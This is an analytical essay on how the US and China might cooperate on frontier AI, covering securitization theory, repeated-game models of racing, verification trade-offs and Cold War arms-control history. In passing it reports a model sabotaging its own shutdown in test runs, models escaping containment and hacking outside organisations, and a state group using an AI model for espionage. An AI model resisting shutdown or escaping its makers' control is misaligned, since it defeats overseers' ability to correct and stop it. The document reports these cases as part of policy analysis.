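# Collective security and arms control for advanced AI: what cooperation between rival states would require

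## What do securitization, collective security and arms control mean?

International cooperation on advanced AI covers the agreements that states, including rivals, might make to limit the technology's dangers. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Both countries' governments see these models as a source of military and economic power. They also see dangers, including cyberattacks on power and water systems, help for terrorists who want biological weapons, and AI systems that act outside their makers' control. Models, chips and attacks all cross borders, so no government can deal with these dangers alone. Diplomats and scholars who discuss such cooperation take most of their vocabulary from the study of war and peace, and much of it from the Cold War.

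### Securitization

Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy and emergency powers. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute with which Buzan and Wæver worked. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) traces the approach to a dispute in the 1990s, when a younger generation wanted to widen the idea of security from military matters to poverty, human rights and the environment. The Copenhagen School feared that governments would then invoke security to step outside ordinary law and debate in these fields too.

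Securitization theory starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some utterances change the world as well as describing it, as when a couple say "I do" at a wedding. A minister who declares something a threat to the nation's survival is also acting by speaking. The minister is the securitizing actor, and the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake (the state, an industry, a religion, a species) is the referent object. An audience, which may be the public or only a circle of generals and legislators, must then accept the claim. Until it does, the declaration is only a "securitizing move". If it does, exceptional measures follow, and the issue leaves the ordinary politics of budgets, hearings and compromise.

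Whether an issue has been securitized does not show whether the danger is real. Road accidents kill far more people than terrorists do, yet governments treat road deaths as routine and have waged wars and built surveillance programmes to counter terrorism. Some critics of the Copenhagen School think climate change is dire enough that governments ought to securitize it.

With AI, companies have declared the threat alongside officials. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Politicians now use the same language. In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI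 contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead.

People who agree that AI is a threat may still disagree about what it threatens. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded the language of twenty-five American texts by government bodies, scientific groups and the press. Most of the scientific groups wrote about a danger to humanity as a whole, which theorists call macrosecuritization, while government bodies wrote about the nation. The researchers counted 696 references to China in a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Militarization made up 10.67 per cent of the report's codings and regulation 3.34 per cent, compared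 with 1.60 and 20.32 per cent for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the commission's language as a logic of threat, with an enemy and a call for urgency, and the order's as a logic of risk, in which officials manage a hazard through precaution. The sample is small and entirely American, and the counts measure what each text emphasizes, not whether it persuaded anyone.

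Attempts to persuade an audience that something is a security threat can fail. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives the example of American officials who present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. European firms that have had good dealings with their Chinese suppliers may not accept the claim, in which case it has no effect on them.

Treating AI as a security emergency can justify a government doing less than usual, whereas emergency powers normally let it do more. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have a nearly irresistible argument against regulating AI companies at all. Policymakers then treat questions with several reasonable answers as a choice between survival and defeat.

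### The security dilemma

The fear of falling behind is part of what John Herz called the "security dilemma" in 1950. Robert Jervis wrote the best-known account of it in 1978. The steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Each government can observe what the other builds but cannot be sure what the other intends, and intentions may later change. Both can end up less safe even though neither wanted a fight.

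Jervis argued that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI, the two are hard to tell apart. An engineer can use a model that finds software flaws to repair a network or to break into one, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its owners are training in it. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers or defenders, and the answer probably differs between fields such as cyber operations and biology.

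Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, traces one round of the dilemma. Although ChatGPT was an American company's consumer product, its success alarmed Chinese leaders, who worried about losing ground to the United States and about the effect of such a system on ideology and the regime's stability. They regulated generative AI at home while pushing to improve China's own models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek then succeeded with its models, Washington became anxious too. Zeng concentrates on the Chinese side, but the sequence fits the theory closely because each side saw the other's progress as a threat and responded with measures that the other found threatening.

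### Four kinds of cooperation

States have several ways of easing a security dilemma, and these differ mainly in how much they ask of a government.

Confidence-building measures are the least demanding form of cooperation. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident or a misreading is less likely to lead to war. Hotlines and advance notice of military exercises are familiar examples. A state that adopts such a measure gives up some secrecy but keeps all its weapons. Lonergan counts the AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 as confidence-building measures because they don't restrict either country's AI development and include no means of verification or enforcement.

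Arms control requires a state to forgo something it could otherwise build or do. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined it broadly as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. This definition does not require friendly relations or disarmament. Two states may keep large arsenals and still agree that certain weapons, or ways of deploying them, make both worse off.

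Some analysts think arms control does not fit AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and negotiators could cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the real competition is over inputs: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. Much of the scholarship agrees with the premise. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military applications. The objection is strong against a treaty that would try to count AI systems like missiles, but weaker against arms control in Schelling and Halperin's sense, which covers conduct as well as numbers. There is also precedent for controlling inputs, since the International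 Atomic Energy Agency has for decades applied safeguards to nuclear material with civilian uses.

Non-proliferation requires those who have a capability not to pass it on and those who lack it not to acquire it. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognised five nuclear-armed states and committed the other members to not acquiring nuclear weapons. Applied to AI, this could mean keeping the most dangerous models away from small actors (criminal gangs, terrorist groups and individuals) or from other states. The United States and China could agree on such a policy without limiting each other, so neither would have to give up much, but the states denied these models may object.

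Of the three, collective security requires the most from states. Members promise to act together against any member that breaks the peace or the rules. This differs from an alliance such as NATO, whose members promise to defend one another against outside attack and usually have a fair idea of who the attacker would be. Under collective security, a state may have to punish a friend, or join a rival in doing so, over a breach that does it no direct harm. The League of Nations rested on this principle, and the United Nations Charter gives the Security Council powers to act on it. No such arrangement exists for AI. It would require Washington and Beijing to commit to acting against any country that broke an agreed limit, including their own partners.

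### How far AI is a security matter in late 2026

Securitization comes in degrees, and by late 2026 AI was highly securitized in both countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on compute (the chips, data centres and computing operations that developers need to train and run AI models). Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for US licences for advanced chips, on the ground that buyers there might divert them to China. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and that the Council directed its release, three days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Shenzhen. Data centres anywhere in the world will also need a licence before they provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China,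 according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, reports that the rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers warrant extra safeguards. Broad executive discretion in the name of national security is close to what the Copenhagen School meant by securitization.

China replied within a day. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of stretching the definition of national security, and Beijing reserved the right to take countermeasures. American officials had presented the measure as closing a loophole, but Chinese officials called it an attack on their technology industry.

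The timing has less dramatic explanations. Reuters noted that Trump often makes threats over technology before meetings with Xi, and that the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. American practice has also lagged behind American rhetoric. The department announced in early 2025 that it would replace an earlier licensing rule, then did nothing until that Monday, while billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. A government wholly convinced that its survival depended on those chips would probably not have waited so long.

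In China, AI is central to the current five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes as calling on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A development plan is ordinary politics, so alone it would be weak evidence of securitization. An essay published on 13 September 2026 by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, is stronger evidence because he heads the country's main intelligence service. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) summarises the essay as a warning about the Communist Party's hold on power and the country's political stability. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) contrasts this with the American debate, reporting that Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart, and that it dismissed Silicon Valley's talk of machines destroying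 humanity as "fearmongering".

Two months later, on 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). 青原 writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that the result might even threaten human survival. 青原 also accuses "certain countries" of over-securitizing AI, blames their repeated export controls for the decline of trust between the great powers, and says this has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay therefore presents AI as a threat to humanity while objecting that other countries treat it as a threat to the nation.

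It is uncertain how much weight to give the essay. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports the China analyst Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. He adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. The essay's modest practical advice is to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there.

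### The double effect

Treating AI as a matter of national security makes cooperation harder in at least two ways. First, it restricts information. Max contrasts commercial AI, which regulators and the public can see into to some extent, with AI that states build for defence and intelligence, which is developed in secret by people who answer only to their superiors. This is a conceptual scheme, not a survey of actual programmes, but if it is roughly right, rivals will know least about the systems they have most reason to fear. Second, it raises the fear of losing, and an official who shares Bessent's view of the biggest risk will see any precaution that causes delay as dangerous.

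History gives some support to the pessimists. The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states have repeatedly failed to take extraordinary action against threats to all humankind. The abstract of his dissertation, reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears*, names consensus or rivalry among the great powers as the central factor. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticizes a widely read 2024 essay that casts the United States as defender of the free world against China. It puts Sears's finding more bluntly: when governments frame a threat to humankind as a national one, action on behalf of humanity tends to fail, and what they do instead often makes matters worse. But the framing might not cause the failure, since bitter rivalry could lead states both to talk in national terms and to fail to cooperate.

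The same framing brings leaders, money and intelligence services to a problem that might otherwise stay with technical committees. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a state acting purely in its own interest can make others safer. If the US government orders AI companies to protect their model weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run) from Chinese spies, it also keeps them from terrorists. If it requires safeguards against the design of biological weapons, every country benefits. They point out that states first gave up biological weapons programmes for national security reasons, and negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards. Governments would also rely on intelligence agencies to watch for cheating under any agreement. The benefit of the money is more doubtful. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled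 on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI faster.

The prospects for cooperation therefore depend largely on which danger leaders have in mind. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect openings for cooperation where governments fear what AI itself could do, through cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of control, because those dangers threaten each state separately as well as all of them together. They expect fewer openings where governments mainly fear that a rival will develop advanced AI first. They prefer ordinary regulation and risk management, with little talk of emergency. But they concede that securitization would probably be needed before a government or an international agency could register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability.

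## Why would rivals who fear each other accept limits?

Rival leaders have a reason to hold back together if they fear the same accident, but fear of each other's success gives them a reason to race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show how strong each reason must be to outweigh the other. Its models treat a government as a single player pursuing survival and prosperity, so they leave out elections, lobbying and quarrels between ministries. They still show how two states can fail to keep a limit that both would prefer.

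### The race as a repeated game

Suppose two states repeatedly choose whether to race towards more capable AI or hold back. A state that races alone receives T, and its rival receives S. If both hold back, each receives R, and if both race, each receives P. In an ordinary arms race, T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If they chose only once, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, so both would end up with P although both prefer R.

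Repetition can change this, because a state that cheats today must live with the answer later. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government places on the next period compared with the present one. Suppose that the rival discovers a cheat after k periods and then races for good. A state that keeps the agreement receives R in every period, worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats receives T for k periods and P ever after, worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Restraint lasts if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

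d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The right side is the gain from cheating divided by what the cheater loses when the rival responds. The left side shrinks with every period of delay.

The result is sensitive to T, as an example with invented numbers shows. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right side is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 about 0.48, restraint survives a delay of six periods but not seven. If security fears raise T to 7, because each government now sees more at stake in being ahead, the right side rises to two-thirds and restraint survives a delay of only three periods. The governments must then catch a cheat about twice as fast, even though they are as patient as before and value the agreement as much.

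The delay lasts until the rival responds, so a violation that spies discover within a month still benefits the cheat if ministers then argue about it for years. S does not appear in the condition because the cheat never receives it, but the victim receives it for k periods, and a government that dreads S may refuse to sign. Repetition also does not guarantee restraint, since two states that expect each other to race will keep racing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that repeated play made competition between the United States and China worse in a model where each side could also sabotage the other.

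### When a lead settles the contest

The condition assumes that the rival can always punish cheating later. If a hidden advance makes the cheating state so strong that the rival's response no longer matters, that state keeps receiving T, which is worth more than receiving R for ever, however patient both governments are. Even a chance of this makes the agreement harder to sustain. Let q be the probability that a breakout (a secret or sudden advance beyond what the agreement allows) wins the contest before the rival responds. The condition then becomes d^k(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the first set of numbers and a delay of three periods, the agreement fails once q exceeds about 31 per cent. The rival must therefore respond before a breakout becomes decisive, and this response window may shrink as AI speeds up AI research.

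People disagree about whether AI could give anyone such a lead. Even an essay in Lawfare that opposes racing accepts that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance, and that coming second could mean annihilation if war followed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a nuclear power's arsenal in a first strike, because the attacker could never rehearse the strike and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep systems off the network. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A state that seemed about to win might also provoke an attack, which would reduce the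 value of trying to win.

If Fearon is right, T is smaller than many officials suppose, but governments act on their own estimates of it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first even if such a strike were technically impossible. He advises the leader in the race not to exaggerate what its AI could do militarily, though companies seeking investment have good reason to do so.

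### When both sides stand to lose

A state's nuclear weapons threaten mainly its rivals, but an AI system that escapes its makers' control could harm the country that built it as well as its rivals. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes such a loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for work on keeping AI under control and discourages the two sides from sharing what they learn. If racing carries a risk of shared catastrophe, the expected harm lowers both T and P. It also lowers S, since a state that holds back would still suffer the disaster its rival causes.

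The table continues the illustration, with R = 3 and d = 0.9 throughout.

| Situation | T | P | S | (T − R)/(T − P) | Longest delay restraint survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Security fears raise T | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 3 periods |
| Racing carries a shared expected loss of 1 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 13 periods |
| Racing carries a shared expected loss of 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | −0.25 | Any |

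In the last row, T is below R, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back has nothing to gain by cheating, and slow detection no longer matters. But P still exceeds S, so a state that expects its rival to race will race too. This is a game of mutual assurance, also called a trust dilemma, in which both joint restraint and joint racing are stable. If two programmes are much more dangerous than one, P may also fall below S, and then each state should hold back whatever the other does.

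Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks) is a trust dilemma of this kind. Trust can fail, they write, because a government that considers domination by a rival as bad as losing control of superintelligence may build it anyway if it thinks the rival might. They doubt that any promise between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so cooperation would have to come from a change in what governments believe about the danger.

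In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how bad the danger must look before rival states would pause. In their model, two states either pause or race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. C is the harm from losing control, expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that the technology will work, their formulas imply that a state should match its rival's pause once C exceeds about 1.6. It should pause while its rival races only if C exceeds about 8.9, because pausing alone cuts its chance of winning from 50 to about 18 per cent. Between those two values the states are in the trust dilemma, and below 1.6 they race.

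Unequal states behave differently. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both paused, then under the same formulas the leader does better by pausing, even alone, once C exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard does better by racing until C reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues use the term "Subversion" for this situation, in which a cautious leader slows down and a less worried follower tries to overtake it. Pausing becomes attractive at lower values of C when the prize for winning is smaller or there is more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

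These thresholds hold only if there is a single round of play and both states see the same cost. Roussel and colleagues say governments take the danger more seriously, but their evidence is mostly American polls, open letters and the founding of safety institutes in 2023 and 2024, which reveal little about Beijing's views. Two of the researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The *Qiushi* essay's warning about models escaping human constraints is better evidence of Chinese concern, if it reflects the leadership's view.

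Private worry within each government may not be enough to make rivals accept limits. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that states race when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. Greater risk makes cooperation more stable, although states may still race. The paper concludes that incentives will favour speed until the two sides build a way to coordinate based on common knowledge of the danger, so that each knows the other sees it too. Recent accidents could help, because both governments can observe them. The Center for American Progress, arguing for American talks with China, cited internal models that had escaped containment and hacked outside organisations.

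### The transparency–security trade-off

An agreement also depends on each side's ability to check the other, and checking has drawbacks that the race game leaves out. Arms control is usually said to be rare because states fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state could always prove its good faith by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. If rivals could answer cheating at once, k would be zero and the condition for restraint would hold however large T was, provided R exceeded P. Coe and Vaynman also find in their own model that if monitoring had no side effects, a deal would always be possible, even with a state that wanted to overturn the existing order. For AI, this would also require a paused state to be able to restart about as fast as a cheat could advance.

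Monitoring does have side effects. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. In Coe and Vaynman's model one state may arm in secret while the other watches and can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up. Fear of losing the deal deters cheating if:

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ dλG − c

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. V is the surplus that the deal creates and a cheater would lose, G is what a newly armed state gains compared with being caught, and c is the cost of arming. The smallest τ that satisfies the inequality is the transparency the deal needs. This minimum is higher if a state could arm quickly or would gain a great deal by arming.

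Transparency (τ) also has a safe maximum. Above it, the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep its word. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if the transparency it requires does not exceed that maximum. States can avoid the problem if national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, reveal enough from outside. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both states can arm.

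Iraq is their starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from a distance, and because Iraq had hidden such work before, only very intrusive inspections would have reassured Washington. But such inspections also threatened Saddam Hussein, because the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. He lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work, and the office that concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

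Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. They could not agree to limit armies and air forces, because a government could quickly call up conscripts or convert civilian aircraft. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

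American and Soviet negotiators faced the same difficulty. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded once each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Medium-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to monitor. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access, with a sensor at one production site that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

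The missile treaty is the most persuasive of these cases because the same two rivals failed to reach a deal over the same weapons, then succeeded with different inspections. But the Soviet Union had a new leader by then, and his wish for better relations may have mattered as much as the sensor. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how much was at stake, but not how often the trade-off prevented a deal.

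AI looks like a hard case. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but inspectors examining an AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it, which could expose both military plans and trade secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, verification needs a lot of transparency, but states can safely allow only a little. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI itself will fail, and would prefer standards that keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Their conclusion may be too strong, since the missile-factory sensor shows that better inspection methods can reduce what a state has to reveal.

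### Would China cheat?

Sceptics of AI arms control think these models miss the nature of the rivalry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay urged the United States to stay ahead of China, wrote that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*). In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing favours limits because it intends to break them. They say American courts and agencies enforce treaties as law, whereas the Chinese Communist Party can ensure that its own people ignore the rules. They cite trade, where they believe China accepted the benefits of agreements and used state power to block enforcement.

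Dodge and Hochberg add that China is behind in the most capable models and in the chips that run them, so a rule that slowed everyone else while China hurried would erase the American lead. They argue that inspectors could not prevent this, because the same model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins without any change that an inspector could count. They mention Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services, and a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude in 2025 to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Instead of a treaty, they want Washington to deny China chips, software and talent, and to advance as fast as possible.

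Others doubt that catching China in a violation would help. An August paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations or act on them, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, thinks the problem exists before any violation occurs. The United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to change it, so in his view no meaningful limit can serve both.

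The prediction that states will cheat is right if T exceeds R and the other side responds too late. This condition applies equally to Washington, but Dodge and Hochberg are right that American journalists, courts and company employees would probably expose an American violation sooner than anyone exposed a Chinese one. Equal inspection rights would therefore not give the two sides equal assurance. The Institute's complaint also concerns delay. If Washington never responds to a violation, d^k falls towards zero and even perfect detection is useless. Dodge and Hochberg's own example, the Versailles Treaty, supports this, since they acknowledge that other governments knew Germany was cheating and did nothing. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the inspections in Germany had worked while they lasted. As for Trachtenberg's argument, a state that wants to change the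 world order may still keep a limit if it expects that cheating would be caught and would leave it worse off.

The evidence about China's conduct is mixed. Chip smuggling and spying show skill in concealment, but they do not break any agreement to limit AI. They also weaken the case for the sceptics' alternative, a policy of denial, which depends on the same controls that smugglers and spies evade. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI rules as the most extensive in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models, so it is wrong to assume that China does not enforce its AI rules. But because those rules serve the party's own purposes, they suggest that Beijing would enforce limits on dangers it fears itself, and offer less reassurance about limits it accepted only to satisfy Washington.

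Whether limits would erase the American lead depends on the size of the lead and the form of the limits. If both countries had to stop at the same level of capability, China could catch up while American companies waited. Limiting the pace of progress, or compute in proportion to what each country already has, would preserve more of the gap but give China less reason to sign. The lead may also shrink without a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests instead that if only the United States can produce a frontier model, it might be able to slow down for a while without China's agreement.

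Dodge and Hochberg recommend speed without weighing the shared risk of losing control of AI against the benefit of being first. They do report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 test runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers told it to allow the shutdown, and they say that controlling the spread of such systems matters greatly. Their advice makes sense if the risk is small compared with the advantage, or if China would race regardless. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, although they think it may feel compelled to if it believes America is. Roussel and colleagues report contrary evidence from industry. In 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

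### How American motives look from Beijing

Chinese officials also have reasons to suspect a trap. A proposal to cap compute could look to them like the American chip controls in treaty form, particularly when American analysts openly recommend denying AI to China "as broadly as possible". Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to build a lead and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength would be no more reassuring. Rendall and colleagues point out that this plan seems to assume the United States could either intimidate China into accepting the regime or disarm it and overthrow its government without intolerable consequences.

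Inspections would add to the suspicion. A list of China's largest data centres, with their power supplies and chips, would help verify a limit, but also help anyone planning sabotage or tighter export controls. After what happened in Iraq, a Chinese security official could refuse access even with no secret programme to hide, and American officials could easily misread the refusal.

Washington could ease some of these fears by accepting limits on its own companies that China could verify. Mueller cautions that reputations change slowly and foreign governments can nearly always find some action that confirms what they already suspect. He thinks inducements work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well. Access to chips could be one such benefit. Washington could expand it in stages while China kept to a limit, and withdraw it if China cheated.

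## What do past arms-control agreements show?

Governments have tried since 1945 to limit technologies with both peaceful and military uses. Their record is the best available test of the arguments about trust and inspection, but it is a weak test because there are few cases and most involve the same two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the purpose, powers and governance of five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological technology and arms exports, and what happened when a member broke the rules. It concludes that any agreement on AI would probably need strong verification. In two older negotiations, over the Baruch Plan and a nuclear test ban, the rivals could not agree on verification.

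### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, begin their account in 1944, a year before the first test, when the physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt of a coming arms race. In March 1946 consultants to the State Department, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer, produced a detailed scheme, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own the raw materials for bombs and carry out all the dangerous work, leaving nations with research and power stations. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would begin a new arms race far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

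Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it harsher. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the punishment might include atomic attack. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, which would expose Soviet secrets while the United States still had its bombs. The United States could then have stopped partway having lost little. Five days after Baruch's presentation, Andrei Gromyko announced a Soviet counterproposal that put the American concession first. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, the veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

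In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarises documents from Stalin's files that show he had some flexibility. After Americans complained that the Soviet proposals left out international control, Stalin let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, propose permanent inspection bodies. But Stalin had started a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

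Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined". Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda, so a fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. The order still matters for AI because a country that proposes controls while it is ahead will seem to want to lock in its lead, and the country behind has reason to catch up before it signs.

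### Three inspections or seven

By the mid-1950s, people in many countries feared the radioactive fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 such tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it was stopping its tests. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. All three governments stopped testing late that year while they negotiated. The pause lasted almost three years without any inspectors, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin.

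Underground nuclear tests were the obstacle to a permanent ban because their tremors could resemble those of earthquakes. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s they usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three, and for a time none. The United States lowered its request to between eight and ten, and by early 1963 to seven.

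The American sampling rule implies about a hundred unidentified tremors a year, which is enough to estimate how much the extra inspections would have helped. Suppose a state hid five tests among a hundred tremors and inspectors chose sites at random. They would visit at least one of the tests about 68 per cent of the time with 20 inspections, 31 per cent with seven and 14 per cent with three. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites. Whether such odds would deter cheating depends on what a state would lose if it were caught, which is outside seismologists' expertise. As Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, the proposals for three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

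The two sides also misunderstood each other. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets apparently thought he would accept two to four inspections a year, while Dean maintained that he had suggested eight to ten. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December to accept the lower "offer", and Kennedy had to correct him. An April 1963 newspaper report archived by Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, cites unnamed sources for a later compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, which was close to the Soviet figure. In July Khrushchev refused to allow any.

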